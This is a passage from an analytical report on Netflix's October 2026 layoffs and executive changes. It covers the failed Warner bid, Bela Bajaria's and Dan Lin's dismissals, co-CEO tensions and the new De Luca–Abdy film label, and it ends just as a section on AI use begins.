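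Netflix still had a large lead among paid services. Amazon's Prime Video reached its highest share ever in May, at 4.5%, according to Nielsen (2026). YouTube is a harder competitor because most of it is free to watch and its creators pay for their own videos, whereas Netflix spends around $20 billion a year on programmes. Netflix has responded partly by making deals with YouTube stars such as Mark Rober and the children's entertainer Ms. Rachel, and by adding video podcasts, which its members watch more during the day and on phones. These figures do not prove that YouTube is taking hours from Netflix. The *Gauge* covers only television sets in one country, while *What We Watched* covers every device worldwide, and Netflix's total was still rising.

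### The failed bid for Warner Bros.

In December 2025 Netflix agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery's film and television studios and its streaming business, including HBO Max. Warner's cable channels, such as CNN, were to become a separate company. In January Netflix listed completing the purchase among its aims for 2026.

Paramount Skydance, a rival studio, wanted the whole of Warner Bros. Discovery, including its cable channels, and kept raising its offer. In mid-February Warner was still preparing for a March shareholder vote on the Netflix deal, according to Netflix's *WBD Files Definitive Proxy Statement and Schedules Special Meeting for March* (2026). Warner's board then decided Paramount's latest offer was better, and Netflix had to match it or withdraw. On February 26 Netflix (2026) declined to pay more. Sarandos and Peters said the deal no longer made financial sense at that price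 and that they had "always been disciplined". They used the word "disciplined" again in October to explain the layoffs.

Netflix received a $2.8 billion break-up fee under its agreement with Warner after Warner accepted a better offer. The fee explains why Netflix's profit in the first quarter of 2026, $5.28 billion, was larger than its operating income of $3.96 billion. Profit is normally smaller because it is what remains after interest and tax. Tax on the fee contributed to a fall in free cash flow in the second quarter, from $2.3 billion to $1.5 billion, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of trouble.

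Paramount has since completed its purchase of Warner. Some reports, including one from ABC News, give the price as $81 billion, and others give $110 billion. The lower figure is the value of the shares Paramount bought. The higher figure is the cost of the whole business, because it also includes the Warner debts that Paramount took on.

The failed bid therefore did not leave Netflix short of money, but it may have increased the pressure on the company. Netflix now has to grow without Warner's films and series, against a competitor that owns both HBO Max and Paramount+. That might have made Sarandos less patient with his own studio's output, though he has not said so publicly.

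### What 1,000 jobs are worth

Netflix has not said how much the layoffs will save. As an illustration, if each job cost the company $300,000 to $500,000 a year in pay, benefits and other expenses, cutting 1,000 jobs would save $300 million to $500 million a year. That is 0.6% to 1% of Netflix's annual revenue, which is about $50 billion at the second-quarter rate. The actual saving could be lower, because the cuts were worldwide and many jobs outside the United States pay less.

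A saving of this size would not help growth, which was investors' main complaint. Netflix also did not need the money. It spent $4.7 billion buying back its own shares in the second quarter alone, and the layoffs would take at least nine years to save that much.

But the saving looks larger relative to the operating margin, which Netflix expects to rise by two percentage points, from 29.5% in 2025 to 31.5% in 2026. If Netflix kept all the money it saved, the layoffs would add between 0.6 and 1 point to the margin, about a third to a half of that increase. Belton had named slower margin growth as one of investors' worries. On the same assumptions, the company would recover the $160 million cost of the layoffs within four to seven months, so they would raise profit only from 2027.

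Saving money is therefore a believable motive for the layoffs, though Netflix did not need the savings. C21Media's *Netflix cutting 1,000 jobs in reaction to engagement concerns, stock price slide* (2026) presented the cuts as a response to slow engagement and a weak share price. The day after the layoffs, Cheng (2026), in *Are Netflix's Layoffs Enough to Quiet Wall Street Concerns?*, also described growth and engagement as the concerns Netflix had to address. The share price is the more plausible of C21Media's two reasons, because investors may reward a company for higher margins.

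Netflix may also spend the savings, as the co-CEOs implied when they promised to invest in "high-impact areas". If live programmes take 5% of a $20 billion content budget, they cost about $1 billion a year, and the savings from the layoffs could pay for a third to a half of that. The forecast for 2027 should give a first indication, since an unusually large rise in the margin would suggest that Netflix was keeping the money.

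The accounts are harder to connect to the two executives. Netflix does not publish its film division's profit or loss, or divide its American viewing between Bajaria's successes and failures. Weak growth in the United States gave Sarandos a reason to want a new content chief, and he cited it afterwards. But growth had been slowing since the start of the year, and he could have acted on it in April or July. Why he chose October, and whether he and Peters agreed about it, depends on private discussions among a few people.

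## What insiders said about Bajaria's dismissal and the two chief executives

Netflix gave no reason when it announced Bajaria's exit, but unnamed sources began offering explanations within hours. On October 26, the Los Angeles Times published an investigation into friction between Sarandos's side of the company and Peters's.

### The press release and The Ankler's account

Netflix's press release said only that Bajaria "is leaving". In it, Sarandos thanked her and credited her with expanding unscripted programmes and launching live events and sport. Rice, who was about to take over her team, thanked her for building it. The release contains no statement from Bajaria. Executives who negotiate their own departure usually contribute a sentence or two, so either she did not leave by choice or Netflix published in a hurry.

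Goldberg's sources told her for a story in The Ankler, a subscription newsletter about Hollywood, that Sarandos spoke with Bajaria on Monday and that the news leaked before Bajaria could tell her staff. They said Netflix had planned to announce Bajaria's exit separately from the layoffs, partly because of her seniority and partly because she, unlike the people laid off, was being replaced.

Nothing Goldberg's sources said contradicts the press release, though Netflix disclosed less than they did. The company wrote that Bajaria "is leaving," which is accurate for someone whose boss has just fired her, and did not claim that she had chosen to go.

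The two accounts conflict on what the change meant. Rice promised in the release to build on "everything she and the team have created", but a former Netflix executive told Goldberg that "this is a total reset". Sarandos later told investors, on October 20, that the strategy needed no fundamental shift, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *Netflix高層震盪與裁員千人 科技與好萊塢文化衝突加劇* (2026). The former executive was closer to the truth about personnel, since Lin was gone within days.

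| Claim in The Ankler | Who made it | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Sarandos told Bajaria on Monday | Unnamed sources | Rice was ready for an announcement by Thursday |
| The news leaked before she could tell staff | The same sources | Puck published first, and mxdwn Movies also reported that staff learned of it from the press |
| The third quarter would probably be Netflix's worst in five years | An insider | Revenue and operating income set records |
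| The layoffs were meant to distract from a lack of hits | The same insider | None |
| Bajaria's firing might be only the start of a reset | The reporters | Netflix confirmed Lin's exit four days later |

The claim of a leak is the best supported of these. That afternoon, Fuster cited "an individual with knowledge" as his source for Bajaria's exit, even though his story also carried Sarandos's official statement. He had probably begun writing before Netflix was ready to confirm the exit.

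Few people could have known what Sarandos told Bajaria on Monday, so Goldberg's sources were probably close to one of them. Their account suits both, because it explains why Bajaria's team heard the news from reporters and clears Netflix of having planned to dismiss her during a mass layoff. That is no reason to disbelieve it, but the claims about the date, the leak and the original plan all come from the same people, so they do not corroborate one another.

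The insider deserves less trust. The insider got the quarter wrong and offered a motive that makes little sense, since a company trying to distract investors from its troubles would not announce its largest layoffs six days before its results. The remark also predates the news about Bajaria, so it is not evidence about her. A rival executive told Goldberg that "someone was going to pay for their rough patch". A competitor has no special knowledge of Sarandos's reasons and has some interest in talking about Netflix's troubles, though the guess may be shrewd.

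Goldberg also reported that Netflix had told department heads to identify expendable employees. If so, managers had at least some say in whom to dismiss, which the co-CEOs did not make clear in their memo. It is still unclear whether "expendable" referred to the employees themselves or to their jobs.

### Whether Sarandos had considered someone else

Before Bajaria's dismissal, people in Hollywood had heard rumours that Netflix might have offered her job to Casey Bloys, who ran HBO and HBO Max. People familiar with his conversations with Netflix told Goldberg that the company had offered him an "open door" but no particular job. David Ellison, who controls the merged Paramount and Warner business, then put Bloys in charge of its streaming services. Observers concluded that Bajaria was safe for a while.

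They were wrong, perhaps because they treated Bloys as the only plausible replacement. The episode is only weak evidence that Sarandos was thinking about a change before October, because an "open door" could have meant any of several jobs and Bloys's side had its own reason to let Ellison know that a rival was interested. Still, the episode is consistent with how quickly Netflix came up with Rice.

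### Bajaria's record

Bajaria joined Netflix in 2016, more than six years before she became chief content officer. *Bajaria Out, Rice In* (Fuster, 2026), an analysis published the morning after her exit, listed *Bridgerton*, *Squid Game*, *Adolescence*, *Arcane* and *Stranger Things* among the hits of her decade there. Only *Adolescence* began after that promotion. *Stranger Things* started in 2016, and the other three in 2020 and 2021, when she was a lower-level television executive.

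Of these series, *Arcane* ended in 2024, and *Squid Game* and *Stranger Things* ended in 2025, so Netflix entered 2026 needing replacements. Most of the series it released that year would have been approved while Bajaria was in charge, so it is fairer to hold her responsible for the weak year than to credit her with all the earlier hits.

The Straits Times reported that recent Netflix shows had lost viewers in their second seasons and that the company's Emmy wins had fallen to a ten-year low. Craig Huber, a media analyst, wrote just before the layoffs that the lack of breakout hits would make it harder to add and keep subscribers. Second seasons are a particular worry for a subscription business because their ratings show whether people who may have tried a new series out of curiosity liked it.

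Other figures in the same story are harder to interpret. Apptopia found that the share of American subscribers who did not open the Netflix app rose 16.6% from a year earlier. Those who did use it spent 73 minutes a day there, up from a year earlier, although the figure had fallen for two quarters in a row. Apptopia tracks mobile apps, so a subscriber who watches only on a television could count as inactive.

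Netflix had about 231 million memberships when Bajaria took over and more than 325 million three years later. She can take only part of the credit, because a crackdown on shared passwords and a cheaper subscription with advertising also contributed. She also brought in live programmes on a scale Netflix had not tried before. Fuster added Major League Baseball and the FIFA Women's World Cup to the deals with WWE and the NFL.

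Bajaria's mixed record does not by itself explain why she had to go in October. Sarandos praised the live programmes in the press release and still wanted more of them. On the earnings call, he complained about American films and series. Most American series take years to make, so he may have reasoned that the effects of waiting another year to replace the person who chose them would last until the end of the decade.

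### Why Rice was an obvious candidate

Sarandos called Rice "one of the most effective at-scale operators in the entertainment industry" and said his relationships with talent were exceptionally strong. Outsiders can partly check both claims.

Rice's Disney group made about 4,000 hours of television a year, including *The Bear*, *Abbott Elementary* and *Shōgun*. Disney received 146 Emmy nominations in 2021 and 147 in 2022. Netflix included these figures in its press release in the same autumn that its own Emmy wins had dropped. Rice had also been Fox's lead executive on the board of Hulu, so he had experience of overseeing a streaming service for one of its owners.

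The release lists the Fox broadcast network and Fox Sports among the businesses Rice oversaw at Disney. This appears to be a mistake, because Disney acquired neither when it bought most of 21st Century Fox in 2019. The Super Bowls and World Cup finals credited to him must date from his years at Fox. They are still relevant to the job because he had run live sport on a larger scale than Netflix has so far.

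His film career supports the claim about relationships, because the film-makers Danny Boyle and Alex Garland have kept working with him for 25 years and presumably trust him. As a production executive at Twentieth Century Fox, he worked with Boyle on *The Beach*, adapted from Garland's novel. At Fox Searchlight he released Boyle's *Slumdog Millionaire*. After Disney he helped produce *28 Years Later*, which Boyle directed and Garland wrote, and Constantin reported that he was also producing Garland's film of the video game *Elden Ring*.

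Rice was also producing the ceremonies for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. Netflix's release did not mention that work.

### Whether the change was a return to basics

Fuster saw Rice's appointment as a return to basics. By his account, engagement had declined during 2026 while Netflix pursued expensive live events, and a larger Paramount was preparing to challenge it. Sarandos had therefore turned to Rice, the former head of Fox Searchlight, to fix the problems and had given him a $20 billion content budget.

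Some of Sarandos's remarks support this. He said at the Bloomberg conference that Netflix would win or lose on its films and series, and in his memo about Rice he wrote of taking the slate to the next level. Netflix's later recruitment of Abdy and De Luca to run a film label also supports it. Smith (2026), in *Netflix's Latest Move Could Forever Change The Streamer's Position In Hollywood*, thought that the pair might bring in "a new era of great films".

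But live programmes get only a small share of Netflix's budget, which does not support the suggestion in "back to basics" that the company had neglected films and series for sport. Bajaria also had experience in scripted television, having run NBCUniversal's television studio before she joined Netflix. Rice's responsibilities include live events, and Sarandos has not announced any plans to cut them back.

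Fuster's description of Rice as the former head of Fox Searchlight is also selective. Rice left that job in 2009 and spent the next 13 years running much larger television businesses, the experience Sarandos stressed. Sarandos seems to have wanted better American hits from someone who could manage hundreds of productions at once, which is a higher standard more than a new direction. Fuster was also writing ten days before Rice started work, so there were no results to judge.

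### The case against having two chief executives

*Netflix layoffs reveal Hollywood-tech culture clash* (Mullick, 2026) summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. Former employees and people in the industry told the newspaper that disagreements had grown since Hastings gave up day-to-day management in 2023, and that having two chief executives had sometimes led to conflicting priorities and slower decisions.

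Only about 1% of the 3,000 largest listed companies in the United States have co-CEOs, according to the research firm Equilar, which would be around 30 companies. Henning Piezunka, who teaches management at the Wharton School, told the newspaper that dividing responsibilities between two leaders can improve decisions. Management experts generally say this works only if the division is clear and the two leaders work well together.

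The division of responsibility between Netflix's two chief executives is clear for decisions that fall well within one man's area. Sarandos alone announced Rice's appointment and wrote the staff memo about it, and nobody has reported that Peters had to agree. The disputes the Los Angeles Times described all concern matters that need both sides of the company.

Games are the most expensive example. Netflix began buying game studios in 2021, and Peters championed the effort as a way to diversify the business and give subscribers another reason to stay. Sarandos reportedly disagreed with him about how much attention and money games should get, amid concern that they were distracting the technology and product teams. Netflix had already closed one studio, Boss Fight Entertainment, and in August 2026 announced it would close two more, Night School and Moonloot.

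The closures confirm that the games business disappointed, at least in its original form, but not that the quarrel took place. A company can close a studio because two executives have come to agree that it is failing, and a month after the closures Sarandos named video games among the investments that would raise customers' interest. Laura Martin, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, questioned whether games and advertising would bring the growth that Netflix had led investors to expect, according to 商傳媒.

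The two sides also disagreed about how to present programmes to subscribers. Product teams used to manage the trailers and thumbnails, the small pictures for each title in the app, using data about what viewers clicked and watched. Under Sarandos the marketing team gained more control over them. The picture that attracts the most clicks may misrepresent the series, which annoys its makers and perhaps the viewers who clicked. But choosing one that marketers like may bring fewer viewers to an expensive series.

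Another reported complaint was that Netflix did not consult its technology team before committing to the two NFL games it streamed on Christmas Day 2024. Live sport is harder to stream than film because Netflix can store copies of a film near its viewers in advance, whereas everyone watching a live game needs the same new footage at once. Engineers would reasonably expect a say in whether the service could cope. Of the reported disputes, this one is the closest to Bajaria's work, but no account connects it with her dismissal.

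The last example is a deal with the French broadcaster TF1 that put its free channels on Netflix in France. 商傳媒 reported that Peters favoured the deal and Sarandos at first opposed it. A programme executive might well object to offering viewers another company's shows, while a product executive might care more about keeping viewers in the app. The companies announced the deal in June 2025 and launched it on June 19, 2026.

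Sarandos's opposition evidently did not last. Goldberg's sources said in October that Netflix was courting Disney, Fox and NBCUniversal for similar channels in its app, which it would be unlikely to do if one of its chief executives still opposed the idea. On TF1, at least, having two chief executives may have delayed a decision without preventing it.

### What the disputes explain about October

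Netflix declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times. A person close to the company denied there was a cultural divide and said the co-CEOs had complementary perspectives and made decisions together. Like the critics, this person was anonymous and had a clear interest, since a company in the middle of a layoff does not want investors to think its leaders are at odds. Some of the former employees may have had grievances against Netflix. Both accounts could still be accurate, because co-CEOs can disagree for months about a French broadcaster and still make the decision together.

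Mullick and 商傳媒 drew on the same investigation, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the disputes took place. Mullick presented the layoffs as one of several pressures that had exposed the tensions, whereas 商傳媒 wrote that the culture clash may have led to the loss of about 1,000 jobs. The examples they gave do not establish this stronger claim, because none shows a disagreement between Sarandos and Peters that led to a decision to cut staff.

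A power struggle also doesn't explain the week's events well. The cuts fell most heavily on product and technology, which would be odd if Peters's side had won, and the content side lost its two most senior executives below Sarandos, which would be odd if his side had won. A simpler account is that Sarandos dismissed Bajaria because he was unhappy with the American slate, while he and Peters made a separate decision to shrink the workforce.

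The disputes could have contributed to the job cuts in a more ordinary way, if they had left two teams working on trailers or engineers spending years on games that few people played. Netflix would then have had work to stop and jobs to cut. That would fit the co-CEOs' phrase "focused choices", but reporters have not found any team that lost jobs because of one of these disputes.

### What the co-CEOs told staff

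The condensed mxdwn Movies account of the co-CEOs' all-staff meeting links to an earlier report by Deadline, a Hollywood trade publication, so the two count as one source. The mxdwn account wrongly includes Bajaria and Lin in the 1,000 job cuts.

Staff were surprised to learn of Bajaria's replacement from the press, which matches what Goldberg's sources said. In a memo, the co-CEOs described Netflix as "built at the intersection of technology and entertainment". This wording doesn't show whether they had heard complaints about a divide, since Netflix has described itself in similar terms for years.

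Peters said the job cuts were over for the time being, and he had a financial reason to keep to that at least until January. A second round of similar size before the end of December would have pushed the fourth-quarter operating margin more than a percentage point below the forecast Netflix had just given investors.

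## Dan Lin's film record, his removal and what followed

Netflix dismissed Lin the day after it announced Bajaria's exit. It had hired him with a fairly clear brief, to make better films for less money, so outsiders can compare his record with what the company asked for.

### The job Lin took over

Scott Stuber, a former Universal executive, joined Netflix in 2017 and spent years persuading admired directors to work for a company that kept most of its films out of cinemas. According to The Playlist's *Netflix Film Chief Dan Lin Says The Streamer “Just Won’t Work”*, he offered directors such as Martin Scorsese and Guillermo del Toro large budgets, creative freedom and, where possible, a limited run in cinemas.

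Before Stuber left in March 2024, Netflix had laid off part of its animated-film team, cancelled projects and turned more to outside producers, according to Kidscreen's *Dan Lin to replace Scott Stuber as Netflix’s movie boss*.

Lin was an outside producer when Netflix appointed him in February 2024. Netflix said the films he had produced since founding Rideback had taken $6 billion in cinemas worldwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix hires ‘It’ producer Dan Lin for top film job* (2024). They included the two horror films adapted from Stephen King's *It*. He had earlier been a senior production executive at Warner Bros., and in 2022 he discussed running its DC superhero films, but the talks ended without an agreement. He had also produced *The Two Popes* for Netflix.

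Lin's experience suited only part of the new job. A cinema producer soon learns how many people will pay to see a film. Netflix's subscribers pay the same fee whatever they watch, so its film chief has to judge a film's worth by how long people watch it and how it is likely to affect subscriptions.

Lin reorganized the division by genre instead of by budget, according to The A.V. Club. In a genre system, the same executives can choose between a cheap thriller and an expensive one, which separate teams would handle in a budget system. Lin hoped the change would give Netflix a wider variety of films. Resonate's *Netflix’s Movie Division Gets a Makeover Under ‘Sherlock Holmes’ Producer Dan Lin* (2024) suggested he might also make fewer films and predicted he would rely on the company's viewing data.

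Lin held the post for about two and a half years. Some reports say "nearly three", which is closer if counted from his appointment in February 2024.

### 88 films and their viewers

The A.V. Club reported that Lin had approved 88 films for production, citing a June 2026 New York Times profile of him. Filmpro's *Дэн Лин покидает пост главы киноподразделения Netflix*, a Russian summary of Deadline's report on his exit, gives 88 as the number of films Netflix either approved or bought under him. Filmpro's description is probably more accurate, since it lists *Emilia Pérez*, which won two Academy Awards, among the notable films of his period, and Netflix bought that film after other companies had made it.

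The 88 films from April 2024 to June 2026 average about 40 a year, which is still a lot for a film chief who described his strategy as making fewer films. Taylor (2026) noted in *5 Things the Next Netflix Film Chief Has to Do ASAP* that Netflix releases more films a year than any of the established studios. But without a comparable figure for Stuber, it is unclear whether the number fell.

Netflix reports a film's audience in "views", the total hours watched divided by the film's length, so two people who each watch half of a film count as one view. Dave (2026), in *Dan Lin deed wat Netflix vroeg maar is nu toch ontslaan*, a post on a Belgian film blog, gave totals for three films from Lin's time. *War Machine* had 147 million views, *Happy Gilmore 2* had more than 135 million, and the romantic comedy *People We Meet on Vacation* had 77 million on a budget of only $14 million. Dave did not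 state what period each total covers, so older films may have had more time to accumulate views.

*People We Meet on Vacation* therefore cost about 18 cents a view. To match that, a $250 million film such as Greta Gerwig's *Narnia: The Magician's Nephew* would need almost 1.4 billion views, more than nine times as many as *War Machine*. The comparison is unfair to *Narnia*, which will also sell cinema tickets, but it explains why a company trying to control its costs would want more cheap romantic comedies.

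Dave argued that Lin still never achieved the steady run of hits that had kept Netflix's top ten fresh under Stuber. Chitwood had credited Belgrad, Lin's deputy, with a steadier supply of films. Both may be right, because releasing films more steadily doesn't guarantee regular hits.

Variety's account was more favorable to Lin, with sources saying Netflix dismissed him even though he had reduced spending and delivered films that subscribers liked (Lang, 2026, *Netflix Film Chief Dan Lin Ousted Amid Mass Layoffs*). Some of those sources may have been his friends, but the viewing totals are consistent with what they said. If Lin failed, he probably failed at something outside his original brief.

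### Films he chose and films he inherited

A live-action film commonly takes 18 months to two years to reach the screen after a studio approves it, and an animated film often takes four years or more. Stuber had therefore chosen most of what Netflix released in Lin's first year and some of what it released in Lin's second.

*KPop Demon Hunters* is the most important case. Netflix released it in June 2025, 14 months after Lin started, but Sony's animation studio had been working on it since at least 2021. Dave did not credit Lin with bringing in the film, but 24matins' *Dan Lin évincé de Netflix après une série de désaccords* (2026) listed it among the successes he had overseen. Lin was in charge while Netflix prepared and released the film, and insiders told Variety that he spent a day a week with the animation team. He therefore deserves some credit for how Netflix handled the film but very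 little for choosing it.

By the same reasoning, Lin shouldn't be blamed for *The Electric State*, an expensive science-fiction film that critics disliked. It came out in March 2025, while he was film chief, but its directors had shot it before he arrived. Dave named it as the kind of film that Lin stopped making.

| Film | Release | Reported result or cost | Lin's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Electric State* | March 2025 | Expensive and poorly reviewed | Inherited |
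| *KPop Demon Hunters* | June 2025 | Academy Award | Inherited, then released |
| *Happy Gilmore 2* | July 2025 | More than 135 million views | Made while he was film chief |
| *People We Meet on Vacation* | January 2026 | 77 million views | Made while he was film chief |
| *War Machine* | March 2026 | 147 million views | Made while he was film chief |
| *Narnia: The Magician's Nephew* | Due February 2027 | Cost of about $250 million | Inherited, then taken off it |

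Sarandos therefore had little more than a year of Lin's own films to judge when he removed Lin. Films that Lin approved will continue to come out through 2027 and perhaps into 2028, and viewers may credit or blame Rice for them.

### The disputes with directors

Variety published the fullest account of Lin's removal on October 19, the day the news came out. The story gave no single cause, according to The A.V. Club's *Fired Netflix film head Dan Lin reportedly had issues with Greta Gerwig*. Variety's sources thought the arrangement was not working and that Netflix needed to do something to satisfy shareholders. Variety also reported that Lin had clashed with well-known directors.

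The most serious clash involved Gerwig, who directed *Barbie*. On a 2026 video call with several executives, Lin was reportedly dismissive of her progress on *Narnia*. Bajaria then contacted the film's producer, Amy Pascal, to make amends, and Gerwig's agent, Bryan Lourd, complained to Sarandos. Lin effectively lost his role on the film.

This is the best supported of the disputes. Other people quoted in Variety's story defended Lin as fair but sometimes too frank, and they did not deny that the exchange took place. If Sarandos did take Lin off a $250 million film, he had already lost some confidence in him. But Lin kept his post after the call, and 24matins noted that the accounts did not present *Narnia* as the immediate cause of his dismissal.

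Lin had come close to admitting the general problem in his June interview with The New York Times. He said that film-makers used to ask him for the truth and "they might not have wanted to hear it", and that he was learning to read people better and to put the truth more constructively. The interview, which appeared before Variety's story, makes the description of him as too frank easier to believe.

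David Fincher and Lin disagreed over money for *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, which was written by Quentin Tarantino, stars Brad Pitt and reportedly cost more than $200 million. Fincher wanted to reshoot large parts of the film, and Lin allowed only a few extra days. According to 24matins, Fincher then ended his overall deal with Netflix, while Dave wrote that he did not renew it. Ending the deal early would suggest more anger than letting it lapse. This account is harder to trace than Gerwig's because 24matins credited no original outlet for it, and The A.V. Club did not mention Fincher in its summary of Variety's report.

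Ben Affleck clashed with Lin over the use of InterPositive, Affleck's AI platform, according to Variety. Affleck's film *Animals* debuted on Netflix in October 2026. The A.V. Club noted that Variety did not explain whether the two men disagreed about using AI at all or about how much of it to use.

Neither The A.V. Club nor 24matins published a reply from Gerwig, Fincher or Affleck. Netflix did not immediately comment on Lin's departure, and the lack of comment is not evidence for or against the stories.

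Lin's brief made some of this friction likely. Netflix had asked him to limit spending, and refusing weeks of reshoots on a film that has already cost $200 million is an obvious way to do that. But the brief did not require him to be dismissive to Gerwig. That mistake was much more damaging than it would have been with a less sought-after director, because after the success of *Barbie* she could easily find work at another studio.

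### Where Lin stood on cinema releases

Reports of a disagreement over cinemas are hard to reconcile because Lin seems to have argued on both sides. In June he told The New York Times that some film-makers still wanted their films in cinemas and that Netflix had accepted that it "just won't work with" them. Harding reports in *Netflix Exec Admits Certain Directors Need Not Apply* that Lin called *Narnia* an exception, not a new standard.

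Insiders told Variety that Lin had helped persuade Netflix's leaders to allow longer theatrical windows for films based on family properties. Dave recalled that in a public discussion of cinemas after Netflix lost Warner, Bajaria treated a cinema release as mostly a stunt and Lin asked for time.

These positions are compatible if Lin judged cinema releases by what they earned. A family film based on a famous book can sell many tickets and then attract children who watch it repeatedly at home. A drama for adults usually sells fewer tickets, so a long cinema run would mainly please its director. Lin may have been willing to release the first kind of film in cinemas but unwilling to promise cinema releases to directors who required them.

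The Playlist offered the less generous explanation that Netflix gave cinema runs to directors powerful enough to demand them. This fits *Narnia* and *Cliff Booth* at least as well. *Cliff Booth* is not a family film, yet Netflix still planned to show it on IMAX screens.

Dave thought Lin's approach had begun to work just as Lin lost his job, and cited *La Bola Negra*, a Spanish-language drama. It opened in four cinemas and took about $277,000, or $69,300 per cinema, which Dave called the best average ever for a film in Spanish. A distributor opening a film in four cinemas can choose the ones with the keenest audiences, so a high average there is a poor guide to how the film would do in hundreds, and it is no evidence of how family films would do.

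Sarandos told investors on October 20 that Netflix remained "streaming-first", though several of its films would now have theatrical windows of 45 days or more, according to Inquisitr's *Pamela Abdy and Michael De Luca join Netflix to launch 5-film-a-year label* (2026). Lin could have said much the same, since Netflix's policy after his removal was still to put most films straight on the service and make exceptions for a few. A disagreement about policy is therefore a weak explanation for his dismissal, and his tone is a better one. Netflix was trying to attract ambitious directors, but Lin had discouraged many of them in a national newspaper in June.

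### Lin's last days at Netflix

Sarandos told Lin on Friday, October 16 that he was losing his job, according to Dave and 24matins. This fits Variety's report that Netflix let him go at the start of the weekend. According to Filmpro's summary of Deadline's reporting, Lin attended the annual Academy gala on Saturday evening, was at Netflix's campus on Sunday for screenings of *La Bola Negra*, and planned to spend Monday in meetings with his teams.

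If Friday is the right date, Lin kept representing Netflix for two days after learning he had lost his post. He may have done so out of loyalty to the film, or because leaving early would have revealed the news.

His only reported statement was a farewell memo to colleagues on Monday, which Variety published in part. He recalled that when he joined, Bajaria had advised him to be himself. He reminded staff that for audiences films "aren't about business" but about feeling something. In the published extracts, he did not explain his dismissal or answer the stories about directors, which came out the same day.

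By then the film division had lost much of its leadership. Netflix had laid off Belgrad, Lin's deputy, on October 14, and it also laid off Sheroum Kim, who ran its work with independent films. If Netflix had intended to keep Lin, it would have been unlikely to remove his deputy without a clear plan to replace him. So Sarandos had probably decided to dismiss Lin, or was at least considering it, before he announced Rice's appointment.

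That would also explain why Lin lost his job before Rice had started. Rice may have asked to make his own decisions about films, or Sarandos may have wanted to spare him from firing someone in his first week. A new content chief would normally want to choose his own film chief, particularly when his predecessor had recruited the existing one. This reason has had less attention than the quarrel over *Narnia*, but it could have been enough for Netflix to remove Lin.

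### The new production label

One of Variety's sources said in October that Michael De Luca and Pam Abdy would "probably" succeed Lin. They had run Warner Bros.' film studio for four years but lost their posts that month when Paramount completed its purchase of Warner. Netflix did hire them, but for a different job.

De Luca and Abdy's new label is to make five films a year. They will report directly to Rice, who told them their first task was to name the label.

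The A.V. Club reported that Netflix will not replace Lin. Inquisitr, which writes its stories with AI tools, cited Variety as reporting that Netflix did not currently plan to hire a new film chief. In October, Variety had expected Netflix to name one within days, but Netflix had not announced an appointment by December 5. Rice's responsibilities already included film, so he was still running the division himself. The arrangement had looked short-term but no longer had an obvious end.

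In October, Netflix seemed certain to fill Lin's post. His departure now looks slightly more like a job cut, but it still does not look like a way to save money, because the company has hired two very senior executives and given them films to make.

De Luca and Abdy had an uneven record at Warner. Rice pointed out in his memo that the studio entered the 2026 Oscars with 30 nominations and that films they had championed won 11 awards, including best picture for *One Battle After Another*. *A Minecraft Movie*, *Sinners* and *Weapons* also did well. But the pair were also responsible for the flops *Joker: Folie à Deux*, *The Bride!* and the Tom Cruise film *Digger*. Rice knew this, and wrote that "creativity is inherently risky". Netflix had told Lin to control costs, yet his successor in charge of films praised risk six weeks after he left.

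The deal's form may reflect what the pair wanted as much as what Netflix needed. Before joining, they had considered starting their own studio and had met financiers, according to a Deadline report relayed by Inquisitr. A label gives them some of that independence without having to raise money. It also spares them the less attractive parts of Lin's job, such as supervising dozens of films that other people chose.

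Their label will be a small part of Netflix's output. If the division keeps approving or buying about 40 films a year, the label's five would be one in eight. Given normal production times, subscribers are unlikely to see its first films before the middle of 2028, unless the pair bring projects that are nearly ready or buy finished films.

### What the new hires suggest about Lin's removal

24matins wrote in October that Netflix was looking for Lin's opposite, someone with close ties to Hollywood. The appointments since then support that, as Rice, De Luca and Abdy all have long relationships with directors. Taylor had also listed rebuilding relations with talent among the next film chief's most urgent tasks. This makes the disputes a more believable reason for Lin's removal than if Netflix had hired another cost-cutter.

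De Luca and Abdy's appointment is limited evidence of what Sarandos was thinking on October 16. They became available only in October, and Netflix might have wanted them even if Lin had got on well with Gerwig. Rice also chose them weeks after Sarandos had dismissed Lin, so their appointment is better evidence of what Rice wanted in November.

The new hires also leave open whether Netflix will embrace theatrical releases. The Hollywood Reporter described De Luca and Abdy as friendly to cinemas and wrote that the industry took their hiring as a sign that Netflix was ready to embrace such releases, at least for its biggest films. Smith imagined them attracting famous directors with unlimited budgets and 45-day theatrical windows. But Netflix did not mention cinemas when it announced the label, and Rice's memo promised films of "every type, size and budget", which must include some low-budget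 films. Smith also wondered whether Sarandos would relax his "45-day cap" for a great director, but Sarandos had spoken of windows of 45 days or more, so he may not have set a cap.

*Narnia* will be the first large test in February 2027. Inquisitr wrote that it would reunite Gerwig with De Luca and Abdy, who worked with her on *Barbie*. But they will arrive about two months before the release, and no one has announced a role for them on the film. A success in cinemas would make it harder for Netflix to refuse the next director who asks for the same treatment. It would also be an awkward vindication for Lin, who reportedly argued for longer runs for family films and then lost his place on this one.

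Netflix has not said who will choose the films that De Luca and Abdy do not make. Rice also oversees every series and live event, so he cannot give dozens of film projects a year the attention Lin could. Genre executives may start approving films themselves, or Rice may add more labels like the new one.

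## Whether AI played a part in the cuts

No published account of the layoff memo, the October earnings call or the all-staff meeting gives AI as a reason for the cuts. In the passages of the memo that CBS News quoted, Sarandos and Peters wrote about a growing business, "high-impact areas" and "focused choices". Six days later, Netflix told shareholders that the staffing changes supported investment in its service, according to EconoTimes. Stout reported that the co-CEOs linked the change of content chief to the soft American market on the earnings call. According to mxdwn Movies' short account of the staff meeting, Peters reassured employees about further cuts.

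The press published only extracts of the memo and summaries of the meeting, so one of the co-CEOs may have mentioned AI without it being reported. But reporters had good reason to include any such remark, because AI was an obvious question about any layoff of engineers in 2026. Investors do not seem to have been demanding savings from AI either, since the fund manager John Belton did not mention AI when he listed their worries in an Associated Press story.

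The full memo and a recording of the meeting would show what the co-CEOs said. New York, where Netflix has an office, may also have a more formal record. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers who file a mass-layoff notice whether automation contributed to the layoffs. Netflix would have had to answer only if its New York cuts were large enough to require a notice, and an employer can easily answer no when the causes are mixed.

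### What Netflix uses AI for

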